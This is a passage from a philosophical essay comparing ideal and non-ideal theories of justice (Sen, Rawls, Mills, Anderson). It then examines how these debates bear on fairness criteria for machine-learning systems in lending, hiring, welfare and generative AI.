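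Sen's mountain example, which Simmons used against him, illustrates the first claim because a surveyor can find out which of two peaks is higher without measuring Everest. openDemocracy recounts a similar example about paintings that also illustrates the second claim. Someone may be sure that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world and still not know whether a Picasso is better than a Van Gogh.

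A defender of the ideal might try to rank the two by their likeness to the *Mona Lisa*. Sen's answer is that likeness is a poor guide to value. A person who prefers red wine to white may like either of them better than a mixture, although the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is. (Economists know a related result about markets as the theorem of second best.)

Sen's positive proposal comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine several rankings into one. He doubts that reasonable people will agree on a single ideal, and illustrates this with three children quarrelling over a flute. One is the only child who can play it, another has no other toys, and the third made it. Each has a serious claim, and Sen sees no impartial way to show that two of them are mistaken. But people who disagree about the best option may still agree on how to rank many pairs of options. Sen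 therefore ranks the pairs on which all the reasonable principles agree and leaves the others unranked.

Here is an invented case. A government facing a famine can do nothing (A), hand out food (B), hand out food and also give cash to the poorest (C), or hand out a smaller ration and offer paid work on the roads (D). Three principles might rank the options like this:

| Principle | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
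|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | D | C | B | A |
| Priority to the poorest | C | B | D | A |
| Reward for work | D | B | C | A |

All three principles rank B, C and D above A, which settles three of the six pairs, but their rankings differ on the other three. So nobody can say which option is the most just, but the government knows that it must not do nothing.

Sen also objects to theories of justice that focus on institutions. He borrows two Sanskrit words for justice: *niti*, which concerns correct rules and organisations, and *nyaya*, which concerns how people's lives actually go under them. In *Justice and the world*, he asks philosophers to concentrate on "what actually happens". Two countries may have the same law entitling every family to cheap grain, while shopkeepers in one sell most of the grain on the black market. Someone who compares only the laws will miss this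 difference.

Rawls can partly answer Sen, since he also says that institutions are just or unjust as they operate and not merely on paper. But he has in mind institutions that officials run effectively and impartially. Sen can therefore still object that Rawls can condemn the corrupt shopkeepers but has little to say about which grain law would do best in a country full of them.

### Standards without a perfect society

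Sen's argument against Rawls proves less than it seems to. Rawls never claimed that people need an ideal to see that slavery is unjust, so if Sen means only that they can recognise gross injustice and some clear improvements without one, he and Rawls agree.

They disagree about harder comparisons, such as the pairs that the famine table leaves open. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a post on an academic blog, defends the other side. It argues that we need transcendental principles to work out how to weigh principles against each other, or whether one generation may bear sacrifices so that later ones can live in a more just society. It adds that activists use transcendental principles all the time.

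This shows that comparison needs standards, but not that it needs a description of the perfect society. The surveyor can compare two mountains using a unit of length, without knowing about Everest. Rawls's difference principle is such a standard. It ranks all four of the imaginary economies described earlier, and it would rank them the same way if none was perfectly just. Sen is therefore wrong to suggest that Rawls's theory doesn't help with comparisons, at least where liberties and opportunities are equal. But he still seems right that people can make these comparisons without a picture of the ideal.

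Sen can meet much of Simmons's objection about low peaks by comparing whole paths and not just next steps. In the table of five societies, the path from B to E ends higher than the single step from B to A. To prefer the longer path, a reformer has to know that E is reachable, but not that it is the best society possible. Simmons's objection defeats a version of Sen's view in which reformers consider only the next step, but pairwise comparison doesn't require them to do so.

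### Mills on ideal theory as ideology

Mills's charge is harsher than Sen's, because he thinks ideal theory does harm. His 2005 article *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* takes over O'Neill's distinction between abstraction and idealisation. Walters, in *Non-ideal Theory as Ideology*, goes through the idealisations that Mills objects to:

- Ideal theorists picture society as a collection of moral equals, so that domination and exploitation appear only as departures from a natural equality.
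- They credit people with powers of reasoning and choice that nobody has.
- They say little or nothing about past oppression and its present effects.
- They suppose that families, markets and courts work as they should.
- They suppose that people see their own society fairly clearly, and overlook the way oppression distorts what both sides notice.
- They assume strict compliance.

Mills asks how anyone could have thought this an appropriate way to do ethics. His own explanation is that ideal theory reflects the experience and interests of a small group, middle- and upper-class white men, who make up far too large a share of professional philosophers. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

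1. The point of moral and political philosophy is to guide action and make the world better.
2. Oppression has shaped actual societies, and people cannot end it without understanding how it works.
3. Ideal theorists leave oppression out of their models and treat it as a mere deviation, which needs no theory of its own.
4. A profession that works mainly on ideal theory will therefore neglect oppression.
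5. This neglect suits the people who gain from oppression, and most philosophers belong to the groups that gain.
6. So ideal theory is an ideology, a distorted view of society that helps to keep unjust relations in place.

Mills has some evidence for the neglect. He found one essay on race among the 88 in a five-volume collection, published in 1999, that covers three decades of writing on Rawls. He also points to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in which one of the three basic principles of justice is about correcting past wrongs. A reader might have expected that principle to start a lively debate on reparations to black and Native Americans. Walters counted the works citing Nozick that contain the word "reparations" and found 18 in the first decade, 31 in the second, 78 in the third, and 293 in the fourth, which began in 2004.

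The counts are rough because they do not show how many works cited Nozick in each decade, so part of the rise may only reflect a growing literature. Walters also mentions that some political philosophers did debate reparations around 1970. Nozick is an awkward example for Mills because his theory contained the principle that the debate needed, and his readers ignored it. That is good evidence about the readers, but it suggests that a theory's idealisations do not explain all of the silence.

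### Which of Mills's premises hold

Some philosophers reject the first premise. G. A. Cohen thought it worth knowing what justice is even if it doesn't change what anyone does. Rawls can't give this reply, because he defended ideal theory as a means of dealing with injustice.

Stahl (2022), in *What (if anything) is ideological about ideal theory?*, examines most of the remaining arguments that ideal theory is ideological. He counts a theory as ideological if it distorts people's view of society and thereby tends to stabilise existing power relations. He thinks the charge is interesting only if it applies to ideal theory as such, not just to Rawls or the American philosophers who followed him.

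The third premise does badly by that standard, because an ideal theorist can recognise that many institutions rest on coercion as well as cooperation, and can develop a detailed account of oppression for the non-ideal part of the theory. But Stahl sides with Mills about history. He uses Ingrid Robeyns's rule that a theorist may leave out an unjust feature of present societies only if it raises no question that the theory is supposed to answer. A liberal may therefore leave out slavery, since no liberal theory could allow it, but not unequal incomes, because she is partly trying to find out which inequalities are just.

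Past racial injustice fails Robeyns's test. Any just society that Americans could reach would have slavery and segregation in its past and have to decide about compensation and remembrance. Stahl calls it a severe defect when ideal theorists ignore this, although they could fix the defect without giving up ideal theory.

Mills's point about distorted perception applies more widely than he intended. If privilege prevents philosophers from imagining a just society properly, it will also affect their judgement about which of two real policies is better. Stahl sees this as no special problem for ideal theory. Both ideal and non-ideal theorists can admit that they may be wrong and try to learn from people in other positions.

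The claim that ideal theory stabilises injustice is harder to test. Stahl thinks the most likely mechanism is crowding out, in which supervisors steer students to ideal theory and hiring committees pass over those who do something else. But nobody has shown that philosophers would otherwise have written something more useful, or that people outside universities would have acted on it, and both would have to be true for crowding out to have kept injustice in place.

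People have also used ideals on behalf of the oppressed, as Shelby does. The feminist philosopher Alison Jaggar lists other examples, including the ideal of androgyny that feminists discussed in the 1970s, her own 1983 proposal for a society without gender or class, Susan Okin's 1989 recommendation to abolish gender, and Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that every person should have. Okin drew heavily on Rawls, but he had let heads of families choose the principles, while she had the parties choose without knowing their own sex. She used the result to criticise how families divide paid and unpaid work. In these cases, imagining a different society helped people notice injustice in their own.

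Mills later used a modified original position to argue for principles of racial justice, so he can hardly have thought every idealised thought experiment corrupt. His argument succeeds as a criticism of what the profession chose to work on for thirty years, and of models of a just society that leave out history, but not as a claim about all ideal theory.

Stahl keeps a narrower version of the charge. He reads Marx and Engels as holding that concepts get their content from the practices in which people use them, and so can change as those practices change. He thinks ideal theorists treat a concept such as justice as if it had one fixed content that philosophers could apply to any practice. This makes it harder for a subordinate group to challenge the concept itself. For example, when feminists began to describe housework as work, an opponent could reply that they were misusing the word. Stahl's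 argument depends on a disputed theory of meaning, and it may apply to more theorists than his title suggests. Non-ideal theorists can be just as rigid about the word "injustice", and Raymond Geuss criticizes both camps for this rigidity.

### Practical relevance as a defence of the status quo

In 2021, Matthew Adams directed a critique parallel to Mills's at Mills's own side, and presented it as equally plausible. In a passage that Walters quotes, he argues that capitalist and managerial attitudes have spread into universities and made people suspicious of any theory without direct practical value. University managers want research with measurable impact, he says, and philosophers who demand "relevance" reinforce that outlook when they think they are resisting injustice.

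It is also about as hard to prove, because both men explain why a way of doing philosophy became popular, and evidence for such explanations is scarce. Even if the method had an unflattering origin, that would not make it a bad method.

Walters (2025) makes a more specific argument about *Private Government*, Anderson's 2017 book on the power of American employers, which describes poultry workers who wear nappies because their supervisors refuse them toilet breaks. Anderson proposes making it easier for workers to leave, putting firmer legal limits on employers, and giving workers constitutional rights and a voice in running the firm. Walters imagines a revolutionary who thinks capitalism causes these abuses and such reforms will never be enough. If non-ideal theorists accept only proposals that a government could carry out soon and piece by piece, they rule out the revolutionary's view before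 considering any evidence about whether it is true.

The argument works against anyone who has such a rule. Sen's procedure doesn't, but it has a different weakness, which is that its results depend on which options somebody puts on the list. The four famine policies did not include land reform, and comparing them pair by pair would never reveal the omission. Anderson's approach is less vulnerable to this problem because she tells theorists to look for causes. If capitalism is the cause of the supervisors' power, a good enough search ought to find it.

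Walters would like philosophers to move between ideal and non-ideal theory as the problem requires, with no rule for when to switch. He suspects that the debate over method has become a way of putting off work on the problems. He notes that upheavals like the civil rights movement have often changed philosophers' convictions about justice before changing their theories. Stahl (2023) similarly thinks that critical theory, the tradition of social criticism descended from Marx, need not be exclusively non-ideal.

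### Anderson's method and the case of segregation

In *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), Anderson takes her method from the American philosopher John Dewey, who treated moral beliefs as working hypotheses. She thinks people mostly act from habit and begin to reflect when something goes wrong. They usually know that something is wrong well before they know what would be best. So inquiry should start with a complaint, look for its causes, and establish whether those causes are unjust and who is responsible for changing them. She treats ideals as proposed solutions, which people test by living with them.

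She gives three reasons for not starting from an ideal. First, principles have to suit the motives and habits of thought that people actually have. Second, a theorist who starts from an ideal is tempted to assume that any gap between the ideal and the world is the cause of the problem, as when someone who pictures a just society as colour-blind concludes that we should stop noticing race. Third, a theory built on an ideal may lack the concepts for some injustices, because they could not arise in the ideal society.

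Anderson's complaint is that black Americans remain worse off than white Americans on virtually all measures of well-being, decades after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Commentators have blamed the culture of poor black neighbourhoods or prejudice among employers. She argues that segregation is a key cause.

Segregation can keep black people out of work even when an employer has no prejudice. Suppose a warehouse in a white suburb needs twenty people, and the manager asks the staff to tell their friends. If the staff live and mix only with white people, hardly any black jobseekers will hear of the vacancies, and those who do may live two bus rides away. A law against discrimination in hiring doesn't help, because the manager has not turned anyone down. Segregation also lowers house prices in black neighbourhoods, which reduces the owners' wealth and the local taxes that pay for schools.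 White people who seldom meet black people as equals then take the resulting poverty for a sign of bad character.

Finding the cause changes who should be held responsible. The manager has done little wrong. But the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency founded in 1934, refused for decades to insure mortgages in many black neighbourhoods. Homeowners wrote racial bans into their deeds, and many suburbs still have planning rules that keep out cheap flats. Philosophers use the term structural injustice for unjust disadvantage that results from the normal working of many institutions, without any single wrongdoer. In such a case it makes sense to hold citizens jointly responsible for repairing the injustice through government, since nobody else can change the planning rules.

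Anderson proposes integration as the remedy. Krishnamurthy, in *Anderson on Democratic Ideals and Racial Integration*, describes it as free interaction, as equals, among citizens from all walks of life in every institution of civil society. In private life, integration is voluntary. Anderson expects it to make citizens more equal, officials more accountable, and a democracy better at solving problems, because people with first-hand knowledge of a problem will take part in solving it.

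The Moving to Opportunity experiment gives an idea of what a test might look like. From 1994 the US government held a lottery among about 4,600 poor families in public housing in five cities. Some of the winners received rent vouchers that they could use only in areas with little poverty. When Anderson was writing, the results showed that the adults who moved were safer and in better mental health but were not earning more. In 2016 the economists Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz found that children who had moved before the age of 13 were earning 31% more in their mid-twenties than similar children whose families had received no voucher.

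So assessments of the policy became much more favourable about twenty years after the first families moved. The experiment also tests Anderson's ideal only indirectly, because the vouchers depended on an area's poverty, not its racial make-up, and many families moved to places where few of their neighbours were white. A hypothesis about how a whole society should live takes a long time to test, and reformers usually have to act before they have the results.

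*The Imperative of Non-Ideal Theory*, a review article on Anderson's book, argues that her approach gives political philosophers insights they need and cannot get from ideal theory. The warehouse example supports this, since no thought experiment about a just society would have revealed how much damage word-of-mouth hiring does in a segregated city.

### Complaints, and people who do not complain

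Anderson cannot start from complaints alone, however. White homeowners in the 1960s also complained, about black families moving into their streets. To uphold one complaint and dismiss the other, Anderson needs a standard, and she uses the principle that citizens of a democracy are entitled to deal with each other as equals. She therefore relies on an ideal from the beginning, not only when she proposes a remedy.

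This objection succeeds against anyone who wants to do without ideals altogether, but not against Anderson, who wants people to hold their ideals provisionally and give them up if they turn out badly in practice. It also doesn't show that ideal theory must come first, as Rawls held, because equal standing is one principle, and a person can apply it to the homeowners without any view about what a perfectly just society would be like.

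Injustices that nobody complains about are harder to deal with. Sen often cites a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said that their health was poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, though there was little reason to think the widows healthier. The widows had learned to expect less, and a theorist who waits for complaints will overlook people like them. Anderson could have researchers measure their health directly, but she would then need some idea of what the widows are entitled to, which the widows have not supplied. One way to work that out is to ask, as Okin does, what people would accept if they did not know their own sex. Ideal theory therefore has a use here that the complaint method lacks, even for someone who agrees with Anderson about nearly everything else.

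Another difficulty is whose experience counts in the test. James (2013), in *The Burdens of Integration*, writes as a black feminist in the same Deweyan tradition. She hoped to use Anderson's book in her own work but finished it unsure whom Anderson was addressing. The question matters because integration burdens some people more than others. A black family that moves to a white suburb may gain a better school, but it may also lose its church and friends and have neighbours who do not want it there. The white families already there may hardly have to change anything. If people test ideals by living with them, the two groups could run the same experiment and report opposite results, and Anderson's method would still need a principle for weighing their reports.

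## The positions on fairness criteria for algorithms

Before a bank that automates its lending scores its first applicant, it has to decide how to weigh one group's interests against another's. Some writers take a rule for weighing these interests from a theory of justice, usually Rawls's. Others think the usual fairness criteria repeat the faults of ideal theory on a small scale. A more recent view is that the two camps are mostly answering different questions.

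### From Rawls's principles to a metric

A fairness metric is a formula that measures how far a system is from meeting a fairness criterion. Developers can choose among many metrics but can almost never satisfy all of them at once. In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, the philosopher Buijsman (2023) argues that an engineer can use technical methods to find the models with the best available combinations of fairness and accuracy, but not to decide which combination to prefer or which fairness metric to use. He looks to Rawls's second principle for a way to make both choices.

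Where a decision affects access to jobs or education, Buijsman applies Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. Computer scientists use "equality of opportunity" for equal true positive rates, which is a much narrower condition. The natural test of a hiring system would be whether an applicant's class background causally affects its results, but this requires an accurate causal model of how class affects schooling, experience and everything else in an application, which developers seldom have. He therefore uses demographic parity instead, sometimes only among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect. Rawls's principle would produce roughly that pattern if talent is spread evenly across classes.

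For other decisions, Buijsman uses the difference principle, choosing whatever leaves the worst-off group best off in absolute terms. To apply it, he asks which kind of mistake hurts that group most. In lending, a false positive is a loan to someone who cannot repay it. Simulations that Lydia Liu and colleagues published in 2018 showed that a lender who imposes demographic parity can leave the poorer group worse off, because many of its members get loans they cannot repay. Buijsman concludes that lenders should watch the false positive rate. In lung cancer diagnosis, he expects false negatives to do more harm, as long as doctors check positive results before starting treatment.

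Buijsman tries the method on a study of American mortgage applications by Leying Zou and Warut Khern-am nuai. An ordinary model's approval rate was 17.4 percentage points lower for black applicants than for others, and a model with a fairness constraint cut the gap to 1.46 points. Approvals of black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, though their average loan fell from about $258,000 to $164,000. These figures imply that black applicants borrowed about $830 million more in total, less than the $1,273 million Buijsman gives. Other applicants borrowed $740 million less, and the overall false positive rate rose by 362%.

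The difference principle allows the smaller loans, and the loss to other applicants, if black applicants gained overall. Buijsman suspects that they lost, because possibly more than half of those approved could not afford their loans. The study did not report that share, so he is guessing at the number his method most depends on. Also, American mortgage application data generally record whether a bank approved a loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. If that is true here, a false positive was someone the bank had turned down but who might have repaid the loan.

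Equalising the rate of false positives may not do the most good, even where false positives do the most harm. For example, a bank that lends to nobody has a false positive rate of zero in every group. Buijsman recognises this and treats the metric as a starting point, with the welfare of the worst-off as the real test. He admits that this test is hard to apply, since developers cannot foresee a system's long-term effects and have no agreed measure of welfare that covers both loans and health. For now, he would measure the goods that the system distributes. He also thinks that the worst-off, even in medicine, are people of low socio-economic status rather than the sickest patients, because Rawls was concerned with people's position in society as a whole. Research on fairness grew out of discrimination law and has mostly left out people of low socio-economic status.

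In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) turn this route into a general procedure. An auditor starts with a concept, such as fairness, and chooses a specific interpretation of it (a "conception") by asking what the concept is for in the given setting. The auditor only then looks for a metric. They concede that the 2023 article's only defence of Rawls's conception was his influence.

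In insurance, that choice determines whether premiums may vary with risk. If people buy insurance to share all their risks, everyone should pay the same premium, however ill or careless they are. If they mean to share only the bad luck that strikes some people and spares others with similar risks, premiums may vary. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also suspect that one metric is rarely enough. An employer who hires by lottery satisfies demographic parity, but most applicants would think that merit should matter too.

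### Whether a single system can fall under Rawls's principles

Rawls meant his principles for a society's basic structure, which is much broader in scope than a bank's lending model. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) objects to researchers borrowing from him because these principles were not designed to govern individual actions, and because Rawls described his account as ideal theory, not as one suited to regulating present conditions.

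Buijsman's reply to the first objection is that companies are part of society. If only governments cared about opportunity and the worst-off, he says, society as a whole would not live up to Rawls's principles. But Rawls's reason for the restriction was that if taxes, schools and property law are fair, people and firms can pursue their own ends within the rules without having to work out how each transaction affects the poor.

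Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that some AI systems belong to the basic structure of society. He reasons that major institutions consist of people and technology working together, so a court that uses risk scores distributes benefits and burdens differently from one that does not.

Rawls gives two grounds for applying his principles to an institution, and Gabriel thinks both apply to AI systems in courts, welfare offices and banks. The first is that the institution helps to maintain "background justice". Many separate transactions, each fair enough, can add up to inequality so great that the poor have to accept whatever terms the rich offer, and institutions such as taxation correct for this. A model that decides who gets credit or benefits can slow or speed the growth of that inequality. For example,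 a lender that labels someone a bad risk will charge them more, and the higher price makes them more likely to default. The second is that the institution profoundly affects people's chances in life, as an AI system does if it can end a family's food subsidy.

If Gabriel is right, officials must be able to justify the system in terms that people with different beliefs could accept, so a company's private goals are not reason enough to use it, and its developers must test it and explain it in plain language. The system must also respect basic liberties, which may now have to include a right to privacy. It should help to offset the effects of class, race and sex on people's prospects, which takes more than treating everyone alike when a decision is made. It must also leave the worst-off as well off as any alternative design would. Gabriel denies that a government can make up for a bad system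 by redistributing money afterwards, partly because Rawls counts the social bases of self-respect among the goods that justice concerns.

The requirement about the worst-off is the least secure of these. Rawls's principles apply to a society's institutions taken together, so a lending model that does nothing for the poor could still belong to a just society if taxes and schools did enough for them. The point about self-respect is a good answer when a system humiliates people, for instance by singling out the poor for suspicion of fraud, but a weaker one when it sets car insurance prices. Gabriel is himself cautious about applying the principles to search engines and recommendation systems, which affect people's lives but may have little to do with background justice.

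### Other theories of justice as formulas

The difference principle is one of several views about how to share out benefits. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, offer a framework in which developers can write each view as a formula. The developers first state what each outcome is worth to the person concerned. Here are invented values for a loan:

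| | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| Bank lends | 10 | −20 |
| Bank refuses | 0 | 0 |

Suppose 100 people from a poor district apply. The bank lends to 40 of them and 36 repay, so the district's total benefit is 36 × 10 − 4 × 20 = 280. The bank then adopts demographic parity with a richer district and lends to 60 of the applicants, of whom 44 repay. The total benefit falls to 44 × 10 − 16 × 20 = 120, less than half of what it was, even though more people have loans.

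Demographic parity does not account for this loss because it treats every loan as equally good for the recipient. In the framework, it is the special case where a loan is worth 1 and a refusal 0, whether or not the applicant can repay.

The developers must also decide which groups to compare, and which people have an equal claim to the benefit. A lender who equalises true positive rates, for example, compares only applicants who would repay, and so assumes that they are the ones with a claim to a loan. The last choice is the pattern of distribution. With E(U) for a group's expected benefit, four common patterns are:

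- Equality: E(U) is the same in both groups.
- Maximin: no other available rule would give the worst-off group a higher E(U). This is the framework's version of Rawls's difference principle.
- Priority to the worse off: the rule maximises k × E(U) for the worse-off group plus E(U) for the better-off group, where k is greater than 1.
- Sufficiency: E(U) reaches a set minimum in every group.

These patterns can lead to different choices. Suppose that a bank has three possible lending rules, with the following expected benefits:

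| Lending rule | Richer group | Poorer group |
|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 40 |
| Q | 60 | 50 |
| R | 45 | 45 |

Only R satisfies equality, but both groups do worse under R than under Q. This is the levelling-down objection, and Baumann and colleagues think it applies to all the standard group criteria, because each requires some kind of equality. Maximin selects Q. Priority to the worse off selects P if k is 2, since P then scores 180 and Q scores 160, but selects Q if k is above 4. If the minimum is 45, Q and R satisfy sufficiency but P does not.

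Levelling down is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. In the doctoral thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) worked out the best decision rules under various fairness constraints and found that, in some cases, a constraint meant to increase fairness left some subgroups significantly worse off.

However, the formulas only partly capture the theories behind them. Philosophers who care about sufficiency usually want every person to have enough, but a group's average can reach the minimum while many of its members fall short. In the maximin formula, the worst-off group is the one that gains least from this particular bank, but Rawls meant the people at the bottom of society, who may never apply for a loan.

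### Fairness criteria as ideal theory on a small scale

The writers discussed so far all derive a metric from a principle, though they disagree about which principle to use. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, object to starting from a principle. They see most technical work on fairness as ideal theory applied to a single decision-maker.

Researchers first choose an ideal, for instance that a person's sex should make no difference to a decision. They may find it in a court case, in ordinary people's intuitions or, less often, in a philosopher's book. Turning the ideal into a metric takes further judgement, because "no difference" might mean that decisions are statistically independent of sex or that sex has no causal effect on them, and a system can meet one condition without meeting the other. They then treat the metric as the system's distance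 from the ideal and try to minimise it. They can adjust the data, the learning process or the score at which a decision changes, but they do not look at anything outside the system.

Fazelpour and Lipton make three charges against this procedure. One is that people who follow it neglect any injustice their ideal leaves out. Nearly all fairness metrics compare groups. A judge who refuses parole to every prisoner, whatever is in the files, treats all groups alike, yet each prisoner had a right to a proper hearing however the others were treated. Researchers also compare only the groups they have listed, usually from discrimination law. If an employer marks people down for height or weight when neither matters to the job, a metric for race and sex may not reveal it.

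They also argue that reducing the distance can be the wrong remedy, because similar gaps may have different causes. Their example is admission to American universities, where demographic parity fails both between white and East Asian students and between white and black students. The first gap favours East Asian students despite a history of discrimination against them, while the second exists because of discrimination against black people. A university that simply enforced parity would treat both gaps as the same fault and turn away Asian applicants in favour of white ones, as if white applicants had been the victims of discrimination. Parity can even harm some of the people it should help, as Lipton and others had found with data on graduate admissions.

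Finally, they object that a metric does not show who ought to act. If sex affects people's education and education affects hiring, an employer's figures combine the effects of schooling with those of the employer's own decisions. The employer may learn that there is a gap, but not how much of it the employer is responsible for closing.

Fazelpour and Lipton would rather have developers start from the causes of injustice, as Anderson does, and predict how a remedy would affect everyone involved over time. They still want metrics as warnings that something needs investigation, but they worry that a company will treat a good score on one metric as proof of fairness and carry on as before.

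Not all of this counts against ideal theory. The case of the judge calls for a fuller ideal, because the judge acts wrongly by violating the prisoners' right to due process. The comparison of admissions is more damaging to ideal theory. The two gaps have different histories, and no formula that contains only group membership and admission rates can distinguish them.

The label "ideal theory" also fits some criteria better than others. Equalised odds would be met automatically if predictions were perfect, because every group would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero. It is a rule for distributing an imperfect system's errors among groups whose base rates may differ. These criteria share with ideal theory the method of setting a standard and trying to get closer to it. Buijsman partly escapes the criticism, since he judges a system by its effects on the worst-off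 and not by its distance from parity. But he gives a bank little guidance on how much of its customers' poverty it has a duty to relieve.

### Structural injustice, substantive fairness and reparation

A bank may also help a poor customer while the cause of her poverty continues. Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, imagines Mandy, a low-paid single mother of two. A large technology company has driven up the cost of housing in her city. Her landlord evicts her to renovate, and she cannot afford to rent anywhere else. Under public pressure, the company arranges low-interest loans and has an algorithm allocate them under a fairness metric. Mandy gets the maximum amount, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice. Rents stay as high as before, and she will probably sink further into debt.

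Kasirzadeh takes her account of what is wrong here from Iris Marion Young, a political theorist who did much to establish the idea of structural injustice. Young holds that everyone who takes part in the process that produces such an injustice shares responsibility for changing it, even if they followed the accepted rules. This responsibility is mainly a duty to help bring about something better, and blame is secondary. How much each person or organisation must do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise with others. The company has far more power than its customers, tenants have a strong interest in change, and a union or a church may already have the means to bring people together. A computer scientist who has satisfied the metric therefore still has responsibilities, including as a citizen.

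Kasirzadeh says that the fair loan decision "might be fully irrelevant" while the injustice behind it continues. For loans in general this seems too strong, because an affordable loan can keep a family housed while people campaign for cheaper housing. Part of the problem in Mandy's case is also that she cannot repay the loan. A lender who measured long-term benefit, as Buijsman recommends, ought to notice that, though no choice of metric would lower her rent. Kasirzadeh wants structural and distributive justice to complement each other.

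Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, drew a related contrast between formal and substantive fairness in a paper first circulated in 2021. Formal fairness concerns only the point of decision, such as how a court's risk score sorts defendants before trial. Substantive fairness also concerns the social conditions that make one group more likely to get high scores, and what a high score does to a person. If defendants with high scores got help with housing or transport to court rather than being jailed, unequal scores would do much less harm. Gabriel cites Green's paper when he argues that AI systems should counteract bias in society, so a follower of Rawls can accept a good part of this criticism.

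Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang go further and call for "algorithmic reparation". Sahlgren reports that they accuse the field of "algorithmic idealism" and think its methods will always be inadequate in a fundamentally unjust context. They want developers to aim openly at repairing past injustice and removing its influence on people today. For example, if an applicant's grandparents lived in a district where the government refused to insure mortgages, an ordinary fair lender might ignore this, but a reparative lender could count it in the applicant's favour.

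*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) proposes combining the two kinds of concern. Developers would test whether a distribution approximately fits their chosen theory of distributive justice, such as equality, sufficiency or maximin, and would check separately for structural injustice. Even if the company's loan scheme passed the first test, the second would give the developers a reason to look at the rents.

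### Sahlgren's six non-ideal approaches

Sahlgren accepts many of these criticisms but thinks they do not all support the same change to fairness research. Philosophers mean several things by "non-ideal theory", as Valentini showed, so a developer who hears that fairness research should become less ideal still has to ask in what respect. Sahlgren describes six possibilities. They are easiest to tell apart in a single case, such as the benefits office with its unequal false positive rates in North and South.

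A negativist tries to explain and reduce unfairness without using a model of perfect fairness. The closest example Sahlgren finds is Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell's proposal that researchers focus on the causes of unfairness in their models. In the benefits office, a negativist would start with the 160 people in North who came under suspicion even though their claims were correct.

A comparativist follows Sen and ranks the available options. Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Luciano Floridi take this approach when they treat fairness as a trade-off between objectives and judge it against another way of making the decision. The office would compare its model with, say, officials who choose files on a hunch, and keep the model if it did better on the objectives that matter. The two false positive rates would not have to be equal.

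On the transitional approach, equal rates might remain the long-term target, and the office would plan a series of steps towards it. Each step has to be feasible, effective and morally permissible. For example, the office might accept unequal rates for a year while it rewrites a confusing form. Developers would also keep measuring the system's effects once it is in use, because a change that helps a group at first can harm it later, as in the lending simulations.

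Other approaches correct false assumptions about the world around the model, including "upstream" assumptions about how the data came about. The philosopher Jonathan Herington has shown that a system can satisfy many standard metrics even when its predictions track historical injustice. To avoid this mistake, the office would find out why North has twice as many errors, and might discover that the district's only advice centre had closed. Sahlgren places the work of Davis and her co-authors here.

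"Downstream" assumptions concern what people do with the results. Developers often suppose that fair predictions will lead to fair decisions, but the people who use a system may misread its results or add their own biases. For example, an official who takes a flag as proof of fraud can suspend a payment instead of making a harmless check, and testing the model alone would not reveal this.

The sixth approach drops the assumption of strict compliance. An employer that removes bias from its own hiring may still achieve little for the whole population if other employers do not do the same. Somebody then has to decide whether those who comply must do more. For Sahlgren, failures of compliance also include software faults, careless users and companies that only pretend to test for fairness. Some failures might call for better data and tools for developers, and others for a regulator who coordinates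 many firms.

Sahlgren argues that these approaches can coexist because they serve different purposes. He borrows a distinction from Alan Hamlin and Zofia Stemplowska between working out what an ideal is and designing institutions to put it into practice. A philosopher who wants to know whether equal false positive rates are part of fairness may assume perfect data, but a welfare office deciding which claims to check cannot. There is a range of more and less idealised work between the two, and a project can be realistic about history but unrealistic about compliance. Some researchers only want to know what fairness in prediction is, whereas Fazelpour and Lipton wrote as if all fairness tools were meant to produce just decisions in an unjust world.

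This is convincing as a description of research, but it is less help to the office, which can use only one model at a time. Suppose one model would make the false positive rates more equal this year, and a cruder one would collect better information about why claims go wrong. The comparativist may prefer the first and the transitional theorist the second. Sen and Simmons had the same disagreement about societies, and it remains even if both approaches are useful. Sahlgren recognises such trade-offs and warns that second-best solutions may not improve justice in the long run.

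### Recognition as well as distribution

All the systems discussed so far help decide who gets a loan, a job, a diagnosis or an official's attention. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) argues that fairness research needs a wider idea of justice now that so many people use generative AI, which produces text, images and sound. Users ask for a picture of a "professional" woman or a "safe" neighbourhood, or have a chatbot play a member of some religious group. The answers can affect how people see each other, even though they don't determine who gets a loan.

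Researchers often judge a model's portrayal of a group by its accuracy. They survey the group's members, train a model to match the answers, and measure how closely it does. Engelmann and Susser agree that false portrayals can do serious harm, but they don't think accuracy is the right standard. Groups change and have disputed boundaries, so there may be nothing stable to match, and members disagree about who may speak for them. An accurate portrayal can also help keep a group in a subordinate position. If nearly all the nurses in a country are women, an image generator that draws nearly every nurse as a woman is accurate, but it may still discourage men from nursing and women from medicine.

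Their own standard comes from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, who holds that justice requires "parity of participation", meaning that all adults can deal with one another as peers. This requires both distribution, so that people have enough resources, and recognition, so that institutions do not treat some kinds of people as worth less than others. Success in one does not guarantee the other, as Fraser illustrates with a black Wall Street banker who cannot get a taxi. The standard also rules out some demands. White supremacists may say that living alongside others as equals hurts their self-esteem, but a society could satisfy them only by subordinating someone else.

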